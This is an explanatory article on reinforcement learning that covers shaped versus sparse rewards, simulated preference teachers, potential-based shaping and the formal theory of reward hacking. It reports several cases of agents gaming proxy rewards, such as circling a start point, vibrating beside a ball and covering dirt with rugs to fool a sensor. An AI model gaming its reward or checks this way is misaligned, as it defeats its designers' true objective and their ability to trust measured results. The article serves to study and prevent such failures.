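# Training on a shaped reward, scoring on a sparse one: simulated feedback and proxy objectives in reinforcement learning

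## Training on a dense signal and scoring on a sparse one

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, where the reward is a number the designer attaches to what the program does. Writing a reward that captures what the designer wants is hard, so some researchers learn it from people instead. A person watches two short clips of the program's behaviour and picks the better one, and a separate model learns to predict these choices. Experiments on this method often replace the person with another program, which picks the clip that scores higher on a detailed hand-written reward. The researchers then score the trained program on a much simpler measure, such as whether it finished its task.

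### Agents, rewards and returns

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. At each time step the agent observes a state, meaning the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and pays a reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state. The agent tries to maximise the return, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines as the sum of all rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

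G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. A discount below 1 keeps the sum finite when the interaction never ends and gives earlier rewards more weight.

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It starts at cell 2 and moves one cell left or right at each step. Entering cell 5, the goal, gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run from start to finish). Every other move gives 0, and the discount is 0.9. An agent that walks straight to the goal makes three moves and receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1, so its return is 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. An agent that never reaches the goal has a return of 0.

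The exponent depends on whether the first reward is discounted. Murphy's definition leaves it undiscounted, which gives 0.81. Discounting it too would give 0.729 for the same walk, and Murphy's own illustration (a reward of 1 after 15 steps, worth 0.86 at a discount of 0.99) follows that second convention. When comparing returns across papers, it helps to check which convention each one uses.

Murphy also works through a one-dimensional world much like the corridor, with three ordinary cells between two end cells, one of which gives a reward of 1. With a discount of 1, moving toward the reward from the middle cell has the same value as moving away from it, because the agent can still turn round and arrive later. With a discount of 0.9, the shorter path is worth more. A success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal, is like the undiscounted case because a slow arrival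 counts as much as a quick one.

### Why sparse rewards are hard to learn from

The corridor's reward is sparse, meaning it is zero except at a rare event. A dense reward gives information at most or all time steps, for instance by rewarding progress. Sparse rewards are popular as final scores because they are easy to specify correctly. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes +1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise as the easier kind of reward to specify.

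Learning from such a reward is hard because every attempt earns the same reward until the agent first reaches the goal. Agents commonly explore by taking a random action now and then, and *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is unlikely to find a long and specific path in a reasonable time. The number of samples needed can grow very fast with the length of the path. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) proves this for a simplified reasoning task, a tree of choices H steps deep. With a sparse reward, the number of samples grows at least as fast as 2^H/H. With extra credit for the correct opening steps, it grows only slightly faster than H. Going from 20 steps to 40 therefore multiplies the sparse lower bound by about half a million and the dense upper bound by a little over two.

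Distance matters as well as length. Vastola, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Curriculum Learning Depends on Reward Sparsity and Competing Optima*, study an agent that picks a single number per episode and earns more the closer it lands to a target. In the dense version, the penalty grows with the squared distance, so even a distant miss gives a useful signal. In the sparse version, the reward is a narrow bump around the target and nearly flat elsewhere. They solve the average course of learning exactly. With the dense reward, learning time grows with the logarithm of the starting distance, so a start ten times farther away adds only a fixed delay. With the sparse reward, in the simplest version of the task, it grows roughly as e^(d²/2)/d², where d is the starting distance measured in widths of the target. Moving the start from three widths away to six makes learning about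 a hundred thousand times slower.

The exponential slowdown comes from a toy model and does not always hold. When the agent must also learn how the target depends on some input, its early errors spread its actions more widely, which in effect widens the target and speeds up learning considerably. But Vastola and colleagues also find that if effort is penalized, learning can settle into a stable state where the agent does almost nothing and "quits" without ever finding the target.

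How much an agent learns from a sparse reward depends heavily on how often it already succeeds. *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a model that solves puzzles by generating video, with a reward of 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 otherwise. Over 1,000 training steps, its success rate on mazes rose from 66.1% to 72.9%. On FlowFree, a puzzle about joining coloured dots, it went from 2.4% to 2.5%. It is worth measuring the success rate before training, because an agent that starts near zero will probably learn nothing from a sparse reward.

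The usual remedy is a shaped reward, which adds dense terms to the true reward to guide learning. In chess, the true reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and *Action Guidance* (2020) describes a possible shaped version with +1 for each captured piece. A learner gets that signal many times a game, but it may learn to capture pieces even when doing so hurts its chances of winning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but poorly aligned with the designer's intent and rewards that are well aligned but hard to optimise.

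### The simulated teacher

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) shaped much of the current method of learning a reward from comparisons. An agent acts in a game or a robot simulator, and a person compares pairs of segments, which are clips of one or two seconds. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the person's choices, and the agent trains to maximise the model's output. The three processes run at the same time, so new clips keep arriving from the agent's current behaviour.

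Christiano and colleagues ran many of their experiments without human judges. A "synthetic oracle" immediately picked whichever clip had earned more of the environment's own reward. Such a program is a simulated teacher, which labels behaviour in place of a human, using a reward function that the agent has no access to.

Simulated feedback saves time and money. Christiano and colleagues' human contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison, and each experiment with real feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. For one Atari game, they estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. The cost grows when every variant of a method needs several repeats. Their graphs reflect this, as the curves for synthetic labels average five runs on the robot tasks and three on Atari, while each curve for human labels shows a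 single run.

The remaining reason for simulating feedback is scientific. An experimenter can judge the trained agent exactly against the reward function in a simulated teacher's code, but can't look up a person's reward function. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives this as a main motive for simulation. It is a benchmark that uses dense rewards for its simulated teachers and counts successes to score its robot-arm tasks. *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) generates its preference labels from a reward for similar reasons, and hides that reward from the agent both during training and afterwards.

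Simulated feedback is a fair substitute for human feedback for some purposes. On simulated robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, apart from one task where human labels did better. Simulated feedback works poorly as a substitute when people notice things that the reward omits.

### From the objective to the reward model

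Four things separate what the designer wants from what the agent maximises: a score, a shaped reward, a teacher's labels and a reward model. In a robot task from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the true objective is to pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds, and the score is the share of episodes in which the robot does so. The shaped reward adds up separate terms for reaching, lifting and holding. If a simulated teacher uses this reward, it compares two clips and labels the one with the larger total as better. The reward model is a network trained to predict those labels, and the agent trains only on the model's output.

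The same paper treats reward design as a search for the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R)), where A is the procedure that trains a policy on R, and F is the designer's score for that policy. It credits Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto (2009) with the distinction between reward and score. With a simulated teacher, the quantity of interest becomes F(A(r̂)), where r̂ is the reward model that the researchers fit to labels the teacher generated from R. Neither the labels nor the fit depends on F.

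Shaping can introduce error because a shaped reward is a proxy, a computable signal that stands in for the true objective, and a proxy can include the right terms but weight them wrongly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments, where agents train on the proxy and are evaluated on the true reward. Some of the faults were harmless. In the traffic environment, penalising acceleration too lightly did not lower the true reward, but penalising lane changes too lightly did.

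Preference labels computed from a shaped reward inherit its errors. *Preference Transformer* (2023) shows two clips of a four-legged robot in a maze. The scripted teacher prefers the clip in which the robot ends up closer to the goal, but a human judge prefers the other because the robot in the first clip has flipped over. The teacher's label is correct under its reward, which has no term for flipping.

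Labels also lose information. A comparison records which clip scored higher but not by how much. The synthetic teacher of Christiano and colleagues compares undiscounted reward totals over a second or two, whereas the agent maximises a discounted sum over a much longer period, so the labels miss any reward that comes after the clip ends. With a sparse reward, both clips often total zero and the teacher can only declare a tie. Christiano and colleagues had such ties in Atari games, and found them tolerable because they never made up a large majority of the data. Avoiding ties is a good reason to base the teacher's labels on a dense reward. Labels can also be wrong, and *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* argues that mistakes which depend on a clip's content are much harder to filter out than random ones.

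Fitting turns labels back into numbers. Christiano and colleagues assume that the teacher prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)),

where S₁ and S₂ are the totals that the reward model assigns to the two clips, and they adjust the model until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The labels do not settle everything. Adding the same constant to the reward of every step changes no prediction, so long as the clips are equally long. Yet that constant can matter a great deal in a task that ends at the goal, because a positive amount on every step pays the agent to stay away from it. The fit is also only as good as the range of behaviour in the clips. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the model captured only part of the true reward, and on Pong the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing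 points without trying to win any.

When the agent is then trained to maximise the reward model's score, it may never find the behaviour that the model rates highest, for the same reasons that make sparse rewards hard. It may also find behaviour that the model rates highly by mistake, because searching for high scores also turns up the model's errors. According to Christiano and colleagues, collecting fresh labels during training helps with this second problem.

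A test of the whole chain can also overstate how much the agent learned from the teacher. Many robot simulators end the episode when the robot falls, and Christiano and colleagues noticed that the agent can learn something about the task from these endings even when it sees no reward. They replaced the endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn from the labels.

### Three separate questions

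When an agent trained this way scores well or badly on the true objective, the result mixes together the answers to three questions.

Whether a shaped reward has the same best policy as the true reward depends on the two reward functions and the environment, and no training run can settle it. In a small enough environment, one can list the policies and compare them. For some kinds of shaping, there is a proof that the best policy stays the same. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), for instance, uses a distance-based bonus to speed up the training of a simulated human in a grid world, and relies on a standard result that a bonus of that form does not change the best policy. Rewarding an agent for capturing chess pieces has no such guarantee. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) trains an agent to convergence on a dense reward, but notes that the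 resulting policy may still be misaligned with the sparse reward.

Even if shaping preserves the best policy, training on the labels may not, because they rank short clips rather than whole episodes. A useful check is to train one agent on the labels and another directly on the reward that the teacher uses to rank the clips. Both agents depend on the same shaping, so it cannot explain a difference between them. Christiano and colleagues made this comparison on the robot tasks. With 700 labels their method nearly matched direct training, and with 1,400 it did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward was easier to learn from than the original.

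Whether the trained agent finds that policy depends on the algorithm, the training budget and the random seed. The best policy for the true sparse reward is the right one by definition, but the FlowFree model still learned nothing from that reward. Conversely, a chess program trained on captures may win more games for a while, because a beginner who takes pieces beats one who doesn't, even if the best policy for captures is a poor way to win. A good success rate partway through training is therefore weak evidence that the reward is sound, and more training on the same reward could lower the success rate again.

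## Adding dense rewards without changing the best policy

Dense rewards help an agent find the goal, but they can also give some other behaviour a higher return than reaching it. The six-cell corridor is small enough that we can calculate exactly when this happens.

### A bonus for every step to the right

The goal lies at the right-hand end of the corridor, so an obvious way to help the agent is to pay it a small bonus b for each step to the right. The goal still pays 1, and steps to the left still pay nothing. An agent that walks straight from cell 2 to the goal collects the bonus three times, and its return is

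b(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.81 = 2.71b + 0.81.

The agent can also stay away from the goal. It walks to cell 4, steps back to cell 3, steps forward again and carries on like this forever, collecting b on every forward step. Its return is

b(1 + 0.9 + 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ + …) ≈ 5.74b.

Looping has a higher shaped return than finishing once b exceeds about 0.268. With b = 0.5, the return from the start is 2.87 for looping and 2.17 for finishing. An agent that maximises this shaped reward therefore never completes the task, and its return on the sparse reward is 0.

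A smaller bonus can leave finishing as the best policy. With b = 0.2, finishing is worth 1.35 and looping 1.15. But raising the discount factor to 0.99 lowers the threshold for a safe bonus from 0.268 to about 0.021, because later bonuses keep more of their value. Without discounting, any positive bonus makes looping the best policy.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell analysed this problem in 1999 and pointed to two earlier experiments in which it had happened. In one, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. The agent earned reward whenever it headed for the goal and lost nothing when it turned back, and it ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres (quoted in Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the 1999 paper). It was rewarded on the part of each circle that led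 towards the goal and not penalised on the rest. In the other, David Andre and Astro Teller rewarded a soccer-playing robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stay beside the ball and vibrate, touching it as often as possible.

### Paying for a change in potential

In the corridor and in the bicycle task, the agent earns something for a move and pays nothing for undoing it. Ng, Harada and Russell's remedy is to give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the usual reward plus

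F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential-based shaping. The agent gains when the potential rises and loses when it falls.

To see what this does to the return, take an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, and add up the shaping terms with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁). These cancel. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and to every later term except the very last, so the whole sum comes to

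γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

In an episode that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero if the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In an episode that ends, setting the final state's potential to zero removes the term. In both cases, the shaped return equals the original return minus Φ(s₀). The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so every policy's return shifts by the same constant and the ranking of policies, including which one is best, stays the same.

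If the potential in the corridor is minus the distance to the goal, it is −3 at cell 2, −2 at cell 3, −1 at cell 4 and 0 at the goal. The three steps of the direct walk then earn shaping rewards of 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. After discounting, these add 3.0 to the return, for a total of 3.81. In the loop, each step back from cell 4 to cell 3 gives a shaping reward of −0.8, and the discounted shaping rewards again add up to 3.0. Finishing still beats looping by 0.81, as it does with the sparse reward alone.

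Moving from cell 3 to cell 4 and back gives shaping rewards of 1.1 and then −0.8, but the agent gains nothing from the trip. At cell 3, it always has 2.0 of discounted shaping reward still to come, whatever it does, and the trip delays that by two steps. The total with the trip is 1.1 − 0.72 + 0.81 × 2.0 = 2.0, the same as without it. This depends on the discounting, and a simulated teacher that adds up rewards over a short clip without discounting would score the trip as +0.3.

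Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which Müller and Kudenko describe in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If a designer assumes nothing about the environment's rewards and dynamics, only shaping equivalent to this form is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. A designer who knows the environment has more options, such as the harmless bonus of 0.2. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by identifying every change to a reward that preserves the optimal policies.

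### Conditions that experiments often break

The proof requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. If their potentials are 1000 and 10, and the agent's current state has potential 0, the shaped reward is 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. The agent prefers the first for any discount factor γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its original reward is 0.

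Leaving out the shaping term on the last step, as Grześ once proposed, doesn't fix this, because the leftover term then comes from the second-to-last state. In the corridor, leaving out the last term reduces the return for finishing from 3.81 to 3.0, the same as looping earns, and the reward for reaching the goal no longer makes any difference.

Time limits cause the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Many experiments stop an episode after a fixed number of steps, and Grześ shows that the state where it stops counts as a final state, even if it is an ordinary state in other episodes. Suppose the corridor's potential is the cell number, except at the goal, where it is correctly set to 0. Walking to the goal then has a shaped return of 0.81 − 2 = −1.19. If episodes stop after 10 steps and the code leaves the last state's potential unchanged, an agent that steps back and forth ends in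 cell 4 with a shaped return of 0.9¹⁰ × 4 − 2 = −0.61, so looping becomes the better policy. Setting the potential to zero at the cut-off lowers the return from looping to −2.

Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, also warn that using finite horizons to save computation biases this kind of shaping. The rule of setting the potential to zero at the cut-off applies to learners that count no reward after it. Some algorithms instead add an estimate of what the agent would have earned by continuing, and these should keep the original potential, because the estimate already has that potential subtracted.

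Adding a constant to every reward also breaks the condition that final states have zero potential. Müller and Kudenko point out that a constant c per step is the same as a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state, including final ones. In the corridor, an agent that never finishes collects 10c, while one that walks to the goal gets 0.81 + 2.71c, so never finishing is better once c exceeds about 0.11. A reward model can easily have such an offset, because it doesn't affect preference comparisons between equally long clips.

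The shaping term and the learning algorithm must also use the same discount. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) includes this requirement in its definition. It is easy to violate by tuning the learner's discount and leaving the shaping code alone. Suppose the corridor's shaping still uses 0.9 and the learner moves to 0.99. Finishing is then worth 4.25, while looping between cells 3 and 4 is worth 16.5 and looping between cells 0 and 1, farthest from the goal, is worth about 43. With negative potentials and a discount of 0.9, each step adds a small reward for being far from the goal, which cancels out only if the learner uses the same discount.

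Some methods change the potential during training, for example by learning it from experience. Devlin and Kudenko proved that this is safe if the shaping uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival in the two states. The terms still cancel because the shaping subtracts, on leaving a state, the same number that it added on entering. If the code looks up the potential again on leaving, and the potential of cell 3 has meanwhile risen from −2 to −1, the agent loses 1 through no fault of its policy. Devlin and Kudenko also tested potentials that change at random and never settle, to show that an agent doesn't need a stable potential to converge.

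*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. However, the proof is about returns and does little to show whether a neural network will learn stably while its rewards change. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), which reviews twelve families of dynamic shaping methods, treats the relation between the speed of change and the learner's stability as unresolved.

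### What shaping can offer a learner

If potential-based shaping leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, its benefit must come from how the agent learns. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) identified that benefit for a common class of algorithms. These algorithms estimate the return from taking each action in each state, which is called a Q-value. After every step, they move the estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state.

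Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but starts with the first learner's initial Q-values plus the potential Φ(s) in each state s. Given the same experience, both learners change their Q-values by the same amount at every step, so their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Most exploration rules depend only on the differences between actions' Q-values. Under these rules, the two learners also choose actions with the same probabilities.

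In cell 3 of the corridor, with the distance potential, the unshaped learner starts with an estimate of −2 for both actions. After a step right, its target is 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9, which is 1.1 higher than its estimate. After a step left, the target is 0.9 × (−3) = −2.7, which is 0.7 lower. These differences, +1.1 and −0.7, equal the shaping rewards for the same two steps. After trying either action once, the learner prefers moving right, well before it first reaches the goal.

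Potential-based shaping therefore acts like initial value estimates, which experience eventually overrides. Depending on their quality, these estimates can greatly reduce or increase the exploration needed. Wiewiora notes that when they are too low, first reaching a goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. When they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it takes only polynomial time, because every untried action still looks attractive. Devlin and Kudenko showed that shaping is no longer equivalent to setting initial estimates if the potential changes during learning, because no initial estimates can account for later changes.

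The ideal first guess is the optimal value function, the best return available from each state. Klassen notes that with this as the potential, the best return under the shaped reward becomes zero everywhere, which makes learning easy. In the corridor, each correct step then gives a reward of exactly 0, and each step left gives a negative reward. A designer who already had this function would not need to train the agent, so in practice the potential is an approximation, such as a distance.

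Even the ideal potential can fail if it does not suit the agent's initial Q-values. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent the optimal value function as its potential in a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the task after 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0.01, it learned quickly. An action looks better than its untried alternatives only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀, where Q₀ is the initial Q-value. If Q₀ is too low, the agent keeps repeating whichever action it tried first, and if Q₀ is too high, it has to try every action.

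Scaling the potential up does not solve this, because the potential must stay within a narrow range. Müller and Kudenko show that it must lie between 0 and 1 when the goal reward is 1, all other rewards are 0 and the starting estimates are 0. The distance potential in the corridor takes values outside this range. If a time limit ends the episode as the agent leaves cell 2, the last step gives a reward of 0 − (−3) = 3, whereas the step into the goal gives 2. Reaching the goal still has the higher full return, but early in training the agent's estimates are based on single steps.

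One proposal is to shift the potential. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones adds b to the reward of every step except the last. The best choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r, where Q₀ is the initial Q-value and r is the ordinary reward per step. In grid worlds with a reward only at the goal, this was the only shift tested that let the agent learn within 250,000 steps. When every step had a reward of −1, the recommended shift made the last step before a time limit look very attractive. Some agents then learned quickly, while others kept returning to where an earlier episode had been cut off.

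A neural network has no table of values to initialise, and its estimates for unvisited states drift during training. In their tests with a deep Q-network, Müller and Kudenko therefore ignored the starting estimates and corrected only for the reward per step. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, and every step gives a reward of −1. The predicted shift of 1 gave the best results there, and only shifts of 0 and 1 solved the task reliably. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole and every step gives a reward of +1. Shifts of zero or below helped, while positive shifts severely hurt performance.

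They also found that smooth potentials can penalize small improvements. When the potential is positive, an improvement earns a negative shaping reward if it is less than (1 − γ)/γ times the current potential. At a discount of 0.99 and a potential of 1, any gain below about 0.01 is penalized. This can easily happen in a robot simulator with short time steps. To address this, they use a potential that grows exponentially with progress.

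The evidence on how much a good potential helps modern deep learners is mixed. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (2026) tested the ideal case in a simulated game between a broker and a trader, where the optimal value function is known exactly. It trained five pairs of agents with PPO, a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same starting weights and market data within each pair. Shaping raised the average payoff by 1.57, with a 95% interval from −5.00 to 8.14, and helped in three of the five pairs. It also made the reward about 75% more variable from step to step. Five pairs are too few to rule out a moderate benefit, but the results show that even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee a large one.

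### When a proxy can never be hacked

Potential-based shaping preserves how the original reward ranks policies, including any mistakes in that ranking. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent in a small grid with four dirty cells and a bin. The true objective was to carry dirt to the bin, but the agent's reward came from a sensor that counted cells that didn't look dirty. A distance-based potential guided the agent to the dirt. After training, the agent scored 23 on the sensor and 0 on the true objective because it had learned to cover dirt with rugs. The shaping did not cause this failure, since the sensor reward was already the same for hiding dirt as for removing it.

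*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair exists, the two are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. An unhackable proxy can still give equal returns to two policies that the true reward distinguishes.

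In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. If the designer rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse combination above a better one. If the designer rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the last room is worth 3 instead, that proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms above cleaning only the last, which is worth more.

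The robot has only eight possible policies, but agents in training usually choose actions at random with adjustable probabilities, which gives them infinitely many. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same return or rank all policies in the same order as the true reward.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum. Each term is the reward for taking an action in a state, multiplied by how often the policy takes that action there, with later occasions discounted. A policy is then a point in the space of these discounted counts, and a reward function is a direction in that space along which the return rises. If two reward functions point in different directions, then from any point with some room around it, some small change in the policy's probabilities raises one return and lowers the other.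 This is impossible only if the two rewards point the same way or one of them gives every policy the same return.

Considering only good policies doesn't avoid the problem. The result still holds among policies within any fixed distance of the best, and among nearly deterministic policies, because each set contains policies whose close neighbors are all in the set too. It does not hold for a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment. Because there are gaps between these policies, one can adjust the reward just enough to make two of them tie without reversing the order of any pair.

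Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list of policies always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a small gap in that result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. A reward can only rank points on a line in one direction, in the opposite direction, or all equally.

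### What this leaves for practical dense rewards

Under this theorem, adding a potential-based reward produces a reward equivalent to the original. Nearly every other dense reward is hackable, but that alone is little help in predicting what will happen in training, because the definition of hackability covers every pair of policies, including pairs in which no one would want either policy.

The corridor shows how strict this is. With a bonus of 0.1 for each step right, finishing is the best policy by a wide margin. An agent that goes to the far end, moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 for 30 steps and then walks to the goal has a true return of 0.02 and a shaped return of 0.44. An agent that loops between cells 3 and 4 forever has a true return of 0 and a shaped return of 0.57. The true and shaped rewards rank these two policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable,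 even though both policies are far worse than walking straight to the goal on either reward.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. They also note that the definition treats the proxy and the true reward symmetrically. A complicated policy that is excellent on the true reward and poor on the proxy therefore makes a pair hackable, although training on the proxy would probably never find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the condition clearly too restrictive as a standard for a reasonable proxy. The theorem does show that a simplified dense reward cannot be safe for every way the agent's policy might change during training.

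For a hand-written dense reward, it is more useful to ask whether the best policy still achieves the true objective, and by what margin. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a study of rewards written by language models, distinguishes bonuses that repeat at every step from one-time bonuses. Repeated bonuses are more dangerous because they can make it worthwhile to prolong an episode. One-time bonuses, such as 0.2 for picking up a key, can't accumulate, though they can still change which route is best. In the corridor, a one-time bonus of 0.2 for touching cell 1 makes a detour worth 0.86, against 0.81 for the direct walk. The agent then wastes two steps in every episode, which a success rate would not show.

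One-time bonuses allow a simple safety check, because an agent that never finishes can't collect more than their sum. In the corridor, if that sum is below 0.81, the direct walk beats every policy that never finishes, however the designer distributes the bonuses. For a bonus given on every step, the check has to use the discounted total, which is ten times the bonus at a discount factor of 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99.

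Letting the task continue after the agent reaches the goal can also avoid the incentive to delay. If the agent stays in the environment for a fixed time and the reward per step rises steadily toward the goal, where it is highest, the best policy in the corridor is to go straight to the goal and stay there.

A designer may be able to convert an existing bonus that works but distorts the best policy into one that leaves that policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) does this for exploration bonuses. The converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a worse policy in two grid-world tasks, and could also speed up training.

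## Generating simulated feedback from a shaped reward

A simulated teacher that labels clips using a dense reward can favour clips that don't reach the goal, even if the best policy for that reward does reach it. The reward model fitted to these labels may also not recover the dense reward.

### From a reward to labels and back

For two segments of equal length, the teacher's label is (1, 0) if the first has the larger total reward and (0, 1) if the second does. The total is usually undiscounted. Some versions also allow (0.5, 0.5) for a tie.

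The formula for P given earlier, which the reward model uses to predict these labels, comes from the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. For a label (y₁, y₂), training lowers the loss

−[y₁ log P + y₂ log(1 − P)].

Suppose the model gives the first clip a total of 0.5 and the second a total of 1.0, but the teacher prefers the first. Then P is 0.38 and the loss is 0.97. A training update raises the first total and lowers the second, in proportion to 1 − P = 0.62. The gradient is the same for every step's predicted reward within a clip, because only the total enters the formula. Training can therefore identify which steps mattered only from many clips that combine them differently.

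Christiano and colleagues also assume that the judge answers at random 10% of the time, which keeps the predicted probability between 0.05 and 0.95. A single wrong label then adds at most about 3 to the loss, whereas under the plain formula there is no limit.

A simulated teacher could report each clip's total reward instead of comparing clips, and the reward model could learn to predict those totals. Christiano and colleagues tried this and found that comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the size of the rewards varies so much there. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better. They also found that it took many more comparisons to get the same result with single frames than with clips.

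### The six teachers in B-Pref

A simulated teacher that always picks the segment with the larger total reward is more consistent than any person. Lee and colleagues therefore built six teachers for B-Pref, a perfect one and five that each differ from it in one way.

| Teacher | How it labels a pair |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Prefers the larger total |
| Stoc | Chooses at random, with the Bradley–Terry probabilities |
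| Mistake | Labels like Oracle, then flips 10% of the labels |
| Skip | Discards the pair if both totals are below a threshold |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold |
| Myopic | Counts the last step fully and each earlier step 10% less than the one after it |

How noisy Stoc is depends on the scale of the reward. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.2 per step right, Stoc prefers a clip with one extra step right only 55% of the time. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the rate rises to 88%, although the best policy does not change. Adding dense terms to a reward can therefore make Stoc more or less reliable.

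The thresholds for Skip and Equal are a tenth of the current policy's average return over a segment of that length. This works for positive rewards. If all rewards are negative, such as minus the distance to a target, the threshold is negative, so Equal never produces a tie and Skip discards nearly every pair. For example, if the average is −100 per segment, the threshold is −10, and Skip discards a pair of segments worth −90 and −110 because both fall below it.

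Lee and colleagues use dense rewards for all four of their tasks because sparse rewards bring a separate exploration problem. Two tasks use simulated walking robots, and in the other two a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a hole. They score the walkers on the same dense reward that the teacher uses, relative to an agent trained directly on it. They score the arm on its success rate, as defined by Meta-world, the benchmark that supplied the arm tasks. Only the arm tasks can therefore show a gap between the teacher's reward and the true objective.

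The arm tasks also needed 10,000 or 20,000 labels, compared with 500 to 2,000 for the walkers. At the 3 to 5 seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, 20,000 labels would take a person 17 to 28 hours.

Both algorithms that Lee and colleagues tested often performed poorly with Stoc and Mistake, the two teachers that can give wrong labels. On the harder walking task, Skip and Equal worked better than Oracle, probably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips trains the model to predict a difference that hardly exists.

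### When the label favours looping

The corridor shows how an undiscounted total can reverse the ranking of two behaviours. With a bonus of 0.2 per step right, an agent with a discount of 0.9 prefers walking directly to the goal (discounted return 1.35) to looping between cells 3 and 4 (1.15). A teacher that adds up rewards without discounting gives the direct walk 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.6, however long the clip continues after the goal. The looping clip gains another 0.2 every two steps, so its total equals the direct walk's at 14 steps and exceeds it from 16 steps on.

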